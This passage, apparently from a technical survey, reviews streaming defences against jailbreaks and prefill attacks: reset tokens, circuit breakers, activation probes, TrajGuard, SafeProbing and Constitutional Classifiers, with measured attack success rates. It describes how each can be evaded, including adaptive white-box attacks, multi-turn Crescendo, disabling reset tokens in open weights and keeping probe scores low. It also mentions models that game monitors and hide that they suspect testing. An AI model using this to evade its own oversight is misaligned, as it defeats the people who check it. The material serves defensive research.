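The training used an α of 0.2, which gives the harmless examples most of the weight. Afterward, a five-token prefill succeeded against Llama-2-7B-Chat 2.8% of the time and a 40-token prefill 4.5%. GCG's success rate on AdvBench requests fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. The success rate of attacks that only vary the decoding settings fell from 84.3% to 1.0% on one benchmark and from 54.9% to 11.3% on another. A judge preferred the model's ordinary answers to those of an older reference model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

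All of these test prefills were shorter than the longest ones in training. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested much longer ones. After 500 tokens of a harmful answer, Gemma-2-9B refused 58.1% of AdvBench requests with mid-answer training and 0.4% without it. The training therefore still helps with longer prefills, but less effectively. It also did little to protect Gemma against attacks through the prompt. AutoDAN succeeded 94% of the time with mid-answer training and 92% without it.

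Other kinds of training can also deepen refusals. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changes the order of a model's training examples. Averaged over three models, this suppressed the 20th to 100th tokens of harmful answers 2.7 times as strongly as standard training on preferred and rejected answers. The method in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) was meant for jailbreak prompts, but it also reduced the average success rate of prefills of 5 to 25 tokens from 49.6% to 21.7% across five models. Against one of those models, Llama3-8B, prefills still succeeded 83.5% to 87.5% of the time. A builder who expects prefills should probably include them in training.

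### Discarding the text so far

A model that refuses midway has still written the harmful beginning. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, added a reset token to the vocabulary. When the model produces this token, the server returns only the text that follows it. The earlier text stays in the model's context, where it can help the model recognise what to avoid.

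In the first of two training stages, the model receives a harmful request and the beginning of a harmful answer, and learns to continue with the reset token and a safe answer. A safety classifier determines where to cut the harmful answer, so that the beginning is just long enough to be recognisably unsafe. The training never rewards the model for producing that beginning, since doing so would make harmful answers more likely.

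The second stage uses pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. In one kind of pair, the preferred answer begins harmfully, resets and then answers safely, while the rejected answer is the complete harmful one. In the other kind, the preferred answer is safe throughout, while the rejected answer starts safely, resets and then turns harmful. This second kind discourages needless resets. Llama-3-8B reset on 0.2% of harmful test prompts after the first stage alone and on 49.9% after both.

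On 1,033 harmful prompts without jailbreaks, Llama-3-8B trained with resets gave unsafe answers 1.5% of the time, compared with 5.2% for a version trained on the same data without resets. For Gemma-2-2B, the rates were 6.1% with resets and 10.8% without. The gap widens when an attacker can ask repeatedly. With ten random samples per prompt, Llama gave at least one unsafe answer to 16% of the prompts with resets and 66% without.

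Zhang, Chi and colleagues also ran three existing attacks and one they designed to counter the reset token. The new attack searches for strings that make the harmful answer likely and the reset token unlikely at every position, and it uses about four times as much computation as standard GCG. Each cell gives the attack success rate for the ordinary model, then for the model trained to reset.

| Attack | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B |
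|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 50.4% → 11.6% | 85.0% → 2.6% |
| GCG | 77.0% → 32.0% | 62.5% → 16.5% |
| AutoDAN | 82.0% → 60.0% | 84.0% → 37.0% |
| Attack aimed at the reset token | 82.0% → 27.5% | 73.0% → 21.0% |

The reset token works well against prefills, because a prefill looks much like the harmful beginnings used in training. It works worst against AutoDAN, whose long, fluent prompts resemble nothing in that training. AutoDAN wasn't designed to defeat the reset token, yet it succeeded more often than the attack that was, so 21% can't be the worst case for Llama. Zhang, Chi and colleagues consider all the models they tested far from adequately robust.

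On the harmful prompts, where resets are frequent, users waited about a second longer for the first useful token, and the system delivered about 12% fewer useful tokens per second. An operator can make resets rarer by subtracting a constant from the reset token's logit. Subtracting 5 divides the odds of a reset by about 148. A reset with a probability of 99.9% would still happen 87% of the time, while one with a probability of 10% would almost never happen. Consistent with this, subtracting 5 removed most of the measured delay at a similar level of safety, while subtracting 20 doubled the rate of unsafe answers.

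An attacker who could make the same adjustment could switch the safeguard off. Zhang, Chi and colleagues therefore assume that users can neither change the token's logit nor write the token into a prompt. This assumption holds when the model runs on a company's server, but not when its weights are open, because users can then forbid the token or read the discarded text.

### Deleting only the harmful passage

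A full reset is wasteful if one offensive sentence appears after several pages of good text. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) proposes going back only as far as the harmful passage and replacing it. The operator can also make corrections more or less frequent for each category of harm, or turn them off for a category.

In that method the model repeats the passage before rewriting it, which takes time. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter command. The model produces one token for the type of violation and another for the number of tokens to delete. The server removes that many tokens from the text it delivers, and the model continues. If the text is streamed to the user, the server has to hold back a few tokens, because it can only delete what it has not yet sent.

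To teach the command, Sel and colleagues inserted harmful passages into good answers, so they knew exactly where each passage began and how the answer should continue. They then used reinforcement learning, with a language model as critic, so that the model also learned from its own mistakes. An answer receives +1 if it is safe throughout or if the model deletes a harmful passage and continues well. It receives −1 if it contains an uncorrected violation, −0.5 if the model deletes something harmless, and −0.2 if the correction fails.

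Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 27% of plain harmful requests after ordinary training, 16% after learning the command from examples and 1% after reinforcement learning was added. When an attacker placed harmful text in the middle of a harmless answer, the rates were 81%, 5% and 3%. Blocking the deletion tokens raised the rate on plain requests from 1% to 18%, so the low rate depends on the model being able to delete text. Scores on four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning barely changed. Training took about 800 GPU hours per model.

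The results against GCG are harder to interpret. Sel and colleagues report that attack success on AdvBench fell from 65.6% to 4.7%, with no change when the attack is also designed to suppress the deletion tokens. But they don't name the model for this test in their results table. All four starting figures, which cover GCG and varied decoding settings, are identical to those Qi and colleagues published for Llama-2-7B-Chat, while Sel and colleagues otherwise worked with Gemma 2 and Llama 3. If the starting figures come from a different model from the one they trained, the drop does not measure the effect of the training.

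### Moving towards a harmless answer

A model can abandon a harmful answer without refusing. In *Align in Depth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a model to move towards a harmless answer on a related subject, which they call progressive detoxification. They argue that training on refusals alone leaves a model dependent on the refusal direction, which attackers can edit out.

They begin with a harmful request and a harmful answer. A language model rewrites the request into a harmless one with similar wording, and the model they want to protect answers it. Training then joins the harmful request, the beginning of the harmful answer and the rest of the harmless answer into one text. Instead of rewarding particular tokens, the training adjusts the activations on this text by minimising:

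−α · cos(h₁, s₁ − b₁) − β · cos(h₂, s₂ − b₂)

Here h stands for the activations of the model in training, b for those of the original model on the same text, and s for those of the original model on the harmless request and answer. The subscript 1 marks the last few tokens before the switch, and 2 marks the harmless continuation. The cosine is 1 when two lists of activations point in the same direction, so training pushes h away from the harmful pattern and towards the harmless one. This applies to only the last few harmful tokens, because the model still needs to detect that what it wrote was harmful. A second term keeps the activations on harmless conversations close to the original model's; without it, the model produced nonsense.

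Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested six attacks on Llama-3-8B. The success rates of three that disguise the request, for example as code or in a cipher, fell from between 16.54% and 93.65% to 0%. GCG's success rate fell from 30.19% to 0.77%. The rate for FLRT, which optimises long prompts, fell from 94.61% to 5.96%, and the rate for SCAV, which edits the activations directly, fell from 66.92% to 7.88%. Refusals of harmless prompts that sound dangerous fell slightly, from 11.89% to 10.09%, whereas most safeguards raise them. About 0.5% of answers contained meaningless tokens.

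The harmless answers matter a great deal. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues replaced them with refusals and kept everything else the same, SCAV succeeded 63.07% of the time, and FLRT's success rate on a sample of 100 requests rose from 2% to 76%.

They also modified FLRT to target the layers their training had changed. The modified attack succeeded 2% to 7% of the time on Llama-3, about as often as the original, so either the safeguard is robust or the modification added little. None of the six attacks is a plain prefill, which is odd for a method trained on harmful beginnings.

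### Inserting a hidden correction

The remaining methods do not change the model's weights. *SAFENUDGE* (Fonseca, Bell and Stoyanovich, 2025) runs a classifier that scores the unfinished answer for harm as the model writes. When the score passes a threshold, the system inserts a short text, hidden from the user, in which the assistant apologises for nearly giving an unsafe response and promises to make the answer safe. The system then repeats the last few visible tokens so that the answer reads smoothly, and the model continues from there. The system intervenes at most once per answer.

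The discriminator can be a separate safety model, such as WildGuard, or a small neural network that takes the latest token's activations as input. Fonseca and colleagues trained the small network on 3,900 examples. To help it distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones, they included answers to harmless rewrites of harmful requests, such as how to donate to a charity instead of how to steal from one.

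They then made Llama-3.1-8B begin its answers to 260 harmful requests with a phrase of agreement. Without a safeguard, 78.8% of the answers were unsafe. The correction reduced this to 45.0% when the small network triggered it and 41.5% when WildGuard did. But WildGuard also judged the answers, which favours it as a discriminator. With Llama Guard as judge, the small network did better, reducing unsafe answers from 55.4% to 25.0%, compared with 27.3% for WildGuard.

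The correction prompts the model to behave as it was trained to, so it fails when the model lacks that training. On a version of the same model without refusals, it reduced unsafe answers only from 98.5% to 93.5%. SafeDecoding failed on such a model for the same reason.

Self-examination is a simpler baseline in which the system prompts the model to check its own answer and replaces the answer with a refusal if the model classifies it as harmful. Fonseca and colleagues found that this left 21.5% of answers unsafe, about half as many as their own method. But they applied it only after the model had finished writing, so a user would have to wait for the whole answer before seeing any of it. Self-examination also lowered the model's score on a test of following instructions from 60.8% to 48.5%, while the hidden correction lowered it to about 55%. Self-examination may still be the safer choice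 for a service whose users can wait.

### Re-inserting the assistant marker

Refusal training teaches the model to decide, right after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, whether to help. At intervals during an answer, for example every 100 tokens, Any-Depth Alignment makes a temporary copy of the conversation and adds this marker again at the end. The user doesn't see the copy, which reuses the computation already done for the text so far.

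One variant lets the model write up to 20 tokens after the marker in a copy of the answer. If these contain a refusal, the system sends the refusal and stops the original answer. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the original answer continues. This requires no training or access to activations, so Zhang, Estornell and colleagues could approximate it through the public interface of Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025. A 100-token prefill had reduced Claude's refusal rate to below 25%, and the method brought it back above 90% at every prefill length they tested.

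The other variant applies a linear probe to the activations at the marker, without generating any text there, and stops the answer if the score is too high. In tests on several model families, these probes distinguished harmful from harmless answers with more than 99.5% accuracy. Probes on the latest ordinary token did consistently worse. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues suggest that the activations at the marker reflect evidence from the whole preceding text because training has tied the decision to refuse to that position.

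*J-Anchor* (2026) independently supports part of this account. It tracks the model's internal signals for harmfulness and refusal through a prefill. Both weaken, but the harmfulness signal stays detectable while the refusal signal falls to the level seen with harmless requests, so the model still represents the harm but no longer acts on it. *J-Anchor* restores the refusal signal as the model writes, which also reduced the success of long prefills.

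The table gives results for Gemma-2-9B. The prefills contain 500 tokens of a harmful answer. The prompt attacks are GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP, which searches through branching variations of a prompt. Llama Guard and Granite Guardian are separate safety classifiers from Meta and IBM.

| Safeguard | Refusals after prefill, AdvBench | Refusals after prefill, HEx-PHI | Average success of four prompt attacks | Harmless XSTest prompts refused or flagged |
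|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 1.3% | 76.5% | 14.0% |
| Mid-answer training | 58.1% | 47.0% | 62.5% | 12.8% |
| Self-examination | 99.2% | 95.0% | 0.5% | 20.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 94.6% | 93.0% | 9.0% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 99.6% | 95.6% | 0.5% | 8.6% |
| Marker with 20-token continuation | 90.8% | 79.2% | 19.5% | 6.2% |
| Marker with linear probe | 100.0% | 99.7% | 2.0% | 0.4% |

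Self-examination looks excellent here, but its performance depends heavily on the model. On Qwen2.5-7B, the four prompt attacks still succeeded 62.5% of the time against self-examination, compared with 5.0% against the probe. The 20-token continuation also depends on the model, because it can only bring out refusals that the model is inclined to give. On Ministral-8B, which refuses less readily, attacks succeeded 60% of the time against the continuation and 2% against the probe.

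Granite Guardian stopped slightly more prompt attacks than the probe on four of the five models tested, so the probe's main advantages are fewer false alarms and faster checks. Each probe check takes about 25 milliseconds, regardless of the answer's length. A separate classifier has to process the whole text, which takes nearly 500 milliseconds for a 10,000-token answer.

The probe also remained effective after the model was fine-tuned. For the Gemma model with mid-answer training, fifty steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions cut the refusal rate after a 100-token prefill from 90% to 10%. The probe still caught more than 99% of harmful answers after 1,000 steps. After fine-tuning on harmful answers, it caught about 90% on Gemma and nearly all on Llama-2. However, prompt attacks became more successful against the probe on Gemma after the harmless fine-tuning, so an operator should test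 the probe again whenever the model changes.

### Testing the evidence for the probe

The near-100% result on every model may partly reflect how the probe was trained and tested. The harmful prefills came from a GPT model that Zhang, Estornell and colleagues had fine-tuned to answer harmful requests at length. They name two public collections of conversations as the source of the probe's training data, but in an appendix they list 11,000 harmful texts from a jailbroken GPT model, apparently the same one. The harmless texts came from the public collections. The probe could therefore have partly learned to recognise how one model writes, which would raise its score on the prefill test.

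The prompt attacks are better evidence on this point because the protected model writes the harmful answer. The probe still reduced their success rate on Gemma from 76.5% to 2.0%, so it must detect more than the GPT model's style. The prefill results may still overstate how well the probe works on harmful text from other sources.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues also held the methods in the table to different standards. For the undefended model and the one with mid-answer training, they searched the next 50 tokens for phrases such as "I cannot", so a model that changed course without such a phrase, or after 60 tokens, counted as failing. The probe and the separate classifiers only had to raise a flag. This difference probably understates how well mid-answer training works, though hardly by enough to close a 40-point gap.

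In the prompt attacks, the system checked the answer every 25 tokens, and a flag at any check counted as a successful defence. An answer flagged at the twentieth check is already 500 tokens long, and the user has already received most of it unless the server holds text back. The success rates therefore don't account for harmful text delivered before the flag.

Frequent checks also make false alarms more likely. If each check wrongly flagged one harmless text in a thousand, independently of the others, an answer with 100 checks would have a 9.5% chance of a false stop. The measured rates are for whole answers, so they include this effect, but only for answers as long as those in the benchmarks. Users would also see more refusals than the probe's 0.4% on XSTest suggests, because Gemma itself refuses 14.0% of these prompts and a probe that can only stop answers can't undo those refusals.

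The largest gap is that Zhang, Estornell and colleagues report no attack aimed at the probe. They used prompt attacks meant to make the model comply, but not to keep the probe score low. An attacker who knew the weights and the probe could search for prompts that do both, as Zhang, Chi and colleagues did for the reset token. Until someone tests such an attack, the 2% figure applies only to attackers who don't know the probe exists.

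A prefill can't affect a monitor that reads only the activations at the user's prompt, because the model computes those activations before it reaches the prefill. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* recommends such a monitor for this reason, but an attacker who can also rewrite the prompt may still evade it.

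## Reading and altering the model's internal activity during generation

The probe in Any-Depth Alignment reads activations at a marker that the system inserts into a copy of the conversation. Other safeguards use activations from the answer itself. A developer can retrain the model so that harmful content disrupts the model's activations, or leave the model unchanged and run code that checks the activations while the model writes.

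### Circuit breakers

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), Zou, Phan and colleagues proposed circuit breakers, a way to retrain the model that targets its ability to write harmful answers. Refusal training leaves that ability intact. They reasoned that many different prompts can lead to the same harmful answer, but that the model needs much the same internal patterns to write it.

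The training uses a set of harmful texts and a set of texts on which the model should not change. The second set contains ordinary conversations, harmless prompts that sound dangerous and, for Llama-3, examples of refusals. Training minimises a loss with two parts:

c₁ · max(0, cos(h(x), h′(x))) + c₂ · ‖h(y) − h′(y)‖

Here x is a harmful text and y a text from the other set. The original model's activations are h, and those of the model in training are h′. The first part is large when the two models' activations on x point in the same direction. If the original activations were (1, 0) and the new ones (0.6, 0.8), the cosine would be 0.6. If the new ones were (0, 1), at a right angle to the original, it would be 0. Because of the maximum, turning the activations past a right angle doesn't reduce the first part any further. The second part is the distance between the original and new activations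 on y, which should stay the same.

At the start of training, c₂ is 0, so only the first part of the loss counts. The weighting then shifts gradually until the two parts count equally. Zou and colleagues applied the loss at layers 10 and 20 of Llama-3-8B and trained only a small set of additional parameters.

When a model already refuses well, a harmful request mostly produces the activations of a refusal, so Zou and colleagues removed the requests from the data and kept only the harmful answers. Leaving refusals out of the second set made the model more robust but less capable. They also tried pushing activations towards one fixed random direction, but the training failed to converge.

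A model with circuit breakers often fails to refuse politely and may instead begin to comply and then stop, or produce nonsense. In one example, Zou and colleagues started the answer with the opening of some harmful instructions, and the model continued with disconnected words and full stops. Its activations had changed sharply while it was processing this prefill, before it wrote anything itself. Zou and colleagues suggest using a probe to detect this change, so that the system can stop and show the user a proper message.

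On Llama-3-8B, the average attack success rate over plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. The success rate of prefills fell from 84.9% to 3.3%, and that of GCG from 44.5% to 2.5%. On Mistral-7B, the average fell from 76.7% to 9.8%. Scores on general benchmarks dropped by less than 1%. However, Llama-3's refusal rate on harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, rose from 2.2% to 6.2%.

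Zou and colleagues also tested circuit breakers on a model that uses tools. They wrote 100 requests for harmful actions and forced the model to begin its answer with a tool call, which works much like a prefill. Circuit breakers reduced compliance by more than 80%.

An experiment by Zou and colleagues counts against the idea that all harmful answers share an internal pattern. They trained separate models with circuit breakers, each on a single category of harm. The model trained only on cybercrime had an attack success rate of 4.4% for cybercrime but 80.1% for misinformation. The model trained on chemical and biological harm had a rate of 1.6% for that category but 59.0% for cybercrime. Training on broader categories generalized better, but developers can't assume that circuit breakers will cover kinds of harm missing from the training data.

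### What later tests of circuit breakers found

*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, published about a month after the original paper, reports that an improved white-box attack succeeded every time against both models. Zou and colleagues had measured success rates of 15.7% and 9.6%.

*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) adds that this kind of attack is unrealistic against a company's private model and matters mostly for models with public weights, which a later section covers.

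Weakness to long conversations matters more for a hosted service, because attackers can exploit it without access to the weights. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tested Crescendo, an attack that approaches its goal gradually over several messages. Across ten harmful goals, 54.2% of automated attempts succeeded against Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers, only slightly fewer than against the original model. Zou and colleagues had limited their claims to single-turn conversations, and this result suggests that the defense does not extend reliably to multi-turn ones.

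Even within one type of attack, the settings can change which safeguard looks better. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) ran a white-box attack with six settings. Under one setting, the attack succeeded 2% of the time against circuit breakers and 20% against RepBend, a related method. Under another, the rates were 12% and 2%. The attack never succeeded more than 2% of the time against the paper's own method, but the six settings may not include the most effective one, as the earlier jump from 9.6% to 100% shows.

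### Reading the activations instead

Zou and colleagues also tested probes that leave the model unchanged. They trained a linear probe and a small neural network on the same data as the circuit breakers, and applied them to every token of the answer. If any token scored above a threshold, the system stopped and returned a refusal. They set the threshold so that the system falsely refused about as often as the model with circuit breakers, which makes the comparison fairer. The averages below cover plain requests and four kinds of attack.

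| Safeguard | Attack success, Mistral-7B | Attack success, Llama-3-8B | False refusals, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6% | 32.6% | 2.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.0% | 9.0% | 6.2% |
| Small neural network | 14.3% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| Circuit breakers | 11.2% | 3.1% | 6.2% |

Circuit breakers did best on average, but the neural network probe came close without any change to the model. However, the probes had an easier test because, as Zou and colleagues point out, the attackers did not know about them and did not try to keep the probes' scores low.

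### TrajGuard

A probe that stops the answer based on a single token reacts to every brief spike in its score. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead tracks the activations over several tokens and calls a language model only if the risk persists.

They start by mapping where harmless and harmful requests lie among the model's activations, using 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions. For each of eight layers, they compress the activations to 64 numbers and record the centre and spread of each group. While the model writes, the system computes a risk score for each layer:

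r = d_harmless − d_harmful

Each d is the Mahalanobis distance to the centre of a group, which takes into account how widely that group spreads in each direction. A positive r means that the activations lie closer to the harmful group. The system averages r over the last eight tokens, leaving out extreme values, and then over the eight layers. The result, r̄, feeds into a running score:

pₜ = 0.2 · r̄ₜ + 0.8 · pₜ₋₁

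When p has been at or above a threshold for three tokens in a row, the system pauses and asks a language model whether the prompt and the unfinished answer are safe. In the main tests, the protected model judged its own answer. If the judging model finds the text unsafe, the system ends the answer there. Otherwise, the system resets p to zero and the protected model continues its answer.

Suppose the threshold is 1 and r̄ jumps from 0 to 2 and stays there. The running score rises to 0.40, 0.72, 0.98, 1.18, 1.34 and 1.48, so the system calls the judge at the sixth token. If r̄ returns to 0 after one token, the score peaks at 0.40 and the system never calls the judge.

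The method depends on harm becoming easier to detect as the answer proceeds. Liu and colleagues found that the model's activations at the end of a jailbreak prompt often resembled those for harmless prompts, but drifted towards the harmful group as the model wrote. This happened almost at once on Vicuna-7B but took more than 37 tokens on Llama-2-7B.

The tests used 12 existing attacks and 100 harmful requests on four models. The safeguard reduced the average attack success rate from 52% to 2% on Llama-2-7B, from 57% to 4% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 75% to 10% on Mistral-7B and from 75% to 5% on Vicuna-7B. Across the four models, an average of about 95% of attacks failed with the safeguard. On the larger Qwen3-32B, attacks succeeded about 5% of the time with the safeguard.

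These rates count only answers that GPT-4o gave the highest harm score, so a moderately harmful answer counted as a successful defence. The comparison with other safeguards also gives TrajGuard an advantage. Qwen3Guard, a separate safety classifier, allowed 7% to 9% of attacks, but Liu and colleagues used it to check only the prompts. It might have matched TrajGuard if it had also checked the answers.

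On Vicuna, TrajGuard added 5.2 milliseconds per token, compared with 42.8 for Qwen3Guard. Liu and colleagues report a false positive rate below 1.5% for TrajGuard. In their results table, refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose by 1.5 percentage points from the 37.0% that Vicuna refused on its own, and refusals of 200 ordinary instructions did not rise.

Most attacks triggered a stop after 18 to 33 tokens on average, but DeepInception took about 86, so a streaming service would have to hold back that much text.

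### Measuring how readily the model would add a warning

Jailbroken models sometimes end a harmful answer with a warning that the content is illegal. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) take this as a sign that the model still detects the harm but tends to continue fluently rather than correct itself. Their method, SafeProbing, exposes this hidden signal by measuring the probability the model assigns to such a warning.

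At a random 20% of the tokens, the system takes the unfinished answer, adds "Note that this is" and computes the probability that the next words are "illegal and unethical". The user never sees this text. The score is the average negative log-probability of those words:

L = −(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(dᵢ | prompt, answer so far, "Note that this is", d₁, …, dᵢ₋₁)

The warning consists of n tokens, d₁ to dₙ, and L is their average negative log-probability (natural log) given the preceding text. L would be high after a bread recipe, where the warning would be out of place. If L falls below 2.0, equivalent to a geometric mean probability of about 14% per token, the system stops the answer and returns a refusal. The method uses the model's output probabilities rather than its activations, so it requires no knowledge of the model's layers.

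An unmodified model can produce the score, but Zhao and colleagues improve the score by fine-tuning a copy of the model to predict the warning after harmful answers and not after harmless ones. The original model still writes the answers, so their quality hardly changes.

Against seven jailbreak methods, SafeProbing with fine-tuning raised the share of harmful requests that ended in a safe output from 31.0% to 95.1% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 12.3% to 98.2% on Mistral-7B. SafeDecoding reached 32.7% and 19.3% in the same tests. Without the fine-tuning, SafeProbing still averaged 90.3% on Qwen and 87.4% on Mistral against three of the attacks. The full method wrongly refused 18 of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest on Qwen and 11 on Mistral.

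The timing of the check makes a large difference. Against AutoDAN-Turbo, a later relative of AutoDAN, Qwen gave safe outputs 28.8% of the time when the system checked only the finished answer, and 93.1% when it checked 5% of the tokens during generation. Checking 20% raised the rate only to 96.0%, so a builder can save most of the computation by checking fewer tokens. On Mistral, checking only the finished answer already gave a rate of 86.9%.

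The score also depends on the exact wording of the phrase. For answers that AutoDAN elicited from the original Qwen model, the median score was 0.35 with "illegal and unethical" but 2.15 with "against the law". At the same threshold, the system would have missed more than half of these answers if it had used "against the law".

### Choosing layers, windows and what an alarm does

There is no standard layer to read. Zou and colleagues used the 16th layer of Mistral and the last layer of Llama-3 for their probes. Liu and colleagues chose the eight layers where the smallest random changes were enough to move a jailbreak's activations out of the harmful region. They treat this as a sign that a layer is sensitive to harm, but they also say that the activations in such layers are easy to manipulate, which could help an attacker. A builder should choose the layers using different attacks from those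 in the final test, as Liu and colleagues did.

A longer window smooths out noise but delays the alarm. The table shows how TrajGuard's settings affected Vicuna-7B. The last column gives the increase in false refusals in percentage points.

| Window | High scores in a row before the judge is called | Attack success | Added false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens | 3 | 7% | 2.4 |
| 8 tokens | 3 | 5% | 1.5 |
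| 12 tokens | 3 | 3% | 1.3 |
| 8 tokens | 1 | 2% | 8.9 |
| 8 tokens | 5 | 10% | 0.8 |

The 12-token window did better on both measures, but Liu and colleagues kept the window at eight tokens to limit the delay. Requiring more high scores in a row reduces false refusals but lets more attacks through.

An alarm can stop the answer immediately or pass it to a more careful check. When Liu and colleagues removed the judge and let the activation monitor stop answers alone, false refusals rose by 18.4 points, compared with 1.0 with the judge. The added time was about 190 milliseconds per answer with the judge and 0.8 without it. Running the judge every 40 tokens without the monitor took 750 milliseconds. The monitor is therefore most useful as a trigger for the slower check. The production probe in Constitutional Classifiers++, which a later section covers, has a similar role.

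Escalation can fail when a judge that reads only text clears an answer that the monitor correctly flagged from the model's activations. TrajGuard reduced the average success rate of attacks that hide the request in a cipher from 29% to 14%. When Liu and colleagues replaced the judge with a classifier trained on other examples of the same attack, the rate fell to about 7%. Since only the judge had changed, the original one must have cleared many answers that the monitor had caught.

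More specific alarms might help the people who review them. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) describes GAVEL, a research project that detects small elements such as "create content" and "personal information" and combines them in logical rules, for example to recognise phishing. Its developers want to build an open collection of such rules, like the ones security teams already share for detecting malware.

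### Can an attacker make the activations look harmless?

A linear probe measures activations in only one direction. Any change at a right angle to its weights leaves the score the same, and because each layer has thousands of activations, many such changes are possible. An attacker with copies of the model and the probe can search for prompts that exploit this. Monitors that combine several layers or use a small neural network make this search harder but do not prevent it.

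How much this weakens the safeguards is still unclear. Liu and colleagues describe attackers with full access to both the model and the monitor as an open challenge, and SafeProbing's main tests used existing jailbreaks that were not designed to defeat it. The re-tests of circuit breakers suggest that attacks designed for a specific safeguard might succeed. Crescendo's success also suggests that an attacker may not need access to the activations, if a gradual conversation can reach harmful content without producing the patterns that the safeguard learned to disrupt.

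Zou and colleagues argue that an attacker has to keep the activations looking harmless through the whole answer, so every token gives the monitor another chance to detect the attack. They credit this continuous checking for their probes' results, but accept that attackers can generally defeat probes easily. They also propose combining probes with circuit breakers, so that an attack would have to both avoid disrupting the model and keep the probe's score low.

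Keeping the weights and the monitor private is probably the strongest protection available to a hosted service, because the attacker then can't calculate how a change to the prompt affects the score. The attacker can still learn by seeing which attempts the service blocks. SafeProbing checks at randomly chosen tokens, so an attacker can't predict when a check will happen, but this does little against an answer that scores as harmless throughout.

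The model itself could also learn to avoid detection. *Rogue AI agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong by an interpretability researcher, raises the concern that models will learn to game an internal monitor if developers use it to decide which models to release. It also notes that deception probes that had done well in earlier work at the UK's AI Security Institute became less accurate on larger models and harder tasks.

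### Activation monitors in late 2026

Leading developers now use activation monitors on their own systems for more than catching jailbreaks. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes internal monitoring with activation probes as the lowest layer. The layers above are a model that reviews flagged activity, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. People respond to the findings. According to *Rogue AI agents*, the probes check every token.

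The need for such monitors has changed what Anthropic's interpretability team works on. The team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how neural networks work, but now concentrates on safety research that could be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that a model's answers and written reasoning may reveal less as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

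Some of the newer tools translate activations into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so. Unlike a probe, which can detect only the property it was trained on, a description can reveal something nobody thought to look for. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

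## Building a classifier that checks the answer as it is written

An output classifier scores the text of an answer for harm and, unlike the monitors in the previous section, does not need the main model's activations. A streaming classifier updates its score at every token and can stop the answer midway.

The first version of Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic released in January 2025, shows how to build a classifier that checks the answer as it is written. Anthropic has since improved on it, but newer guards still follow many of the same steps. Sharma and colleagues trained two classifiers, one that reads only the prompt and another that reads only the answer. The input classifier also blocks prompts that try to set up a code, because the output classifier may not recognise harmful content written in it.

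### From a written policy to training data

The work starts with a constitution, a plain-language list of the content to block and the content to allow. The published example, on chemical weapons, forbids content about acquiring, producing and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals, and about getting around the controls on them. The permitted list is much longer. It covers ordinary chemistry, from medicines to school experiments, and unrelated topics such as gardening. It also includes other kinds of harm, such as counterfeiting, so that the classifier learns to react only to chemical weapons.

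The permitted list helps catch attacks as well as avoid false refusals. Sharma and colleagues found that adding data generated from this list to a general pool of harmless training text improved the classifiers' robustness by more than 40%. Without this data, a classifier probably gives harmless chemistry questions higher scores, so the operator has to raise the threshold to let them through, and more attacks stay below it.

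A language model without safety training then writes requests for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes accidental refusals, which could otherwise enter the training data as examples of harm. The system then turns each example into many variants by translating it, paraphrasing it, rewriting it in the style of known jailbreaks, and combining these changes. Each variant keeps the original label because its meaning is unchanged. Classifiers generally improved with more training data and more kinds of variation.

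For an early prototype, a language model also generated new attacks for the training data. Sharma and colleagues dropped this step from the later system because the supposedly harmless examples it produced were too close to the forbidden categories. The last part of the training data is a set of ordinary harmless prompts and answers, which Anthropic collected from contractors rather than from its users' conversations.

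### Training it to score every token

The output classifier is a language model with one added linear layer, which turns the activations at each token into a score between 0 and 1. It resembles a probe, but training adjusts the whole network, and its input is text that another model wrote. Starting from a base model worked better than starting from a chat model, probably because chat training had already trained it on a different standard of what counts as harmful.

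The labels describe complete answers. Let y be 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and let pₜ be the predicted probability of harm after t tokens. Training minimises:

λ · L_text + Σₜ [−y · log pₜ − (1 − y) · log(1 − pₜ)]

L_text is the usual next-token prediction loss, which guards against overfitting, and λ sets its weight. The sum compares the prediction at every token with the label of the whole answer.

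At the start of training, pₜ is simply the score sₜ at that token. It then changes gradually into the highest score so far:

pₜ = (1 − ω) · sₜ + ω · max(s₁, …, sₜ)

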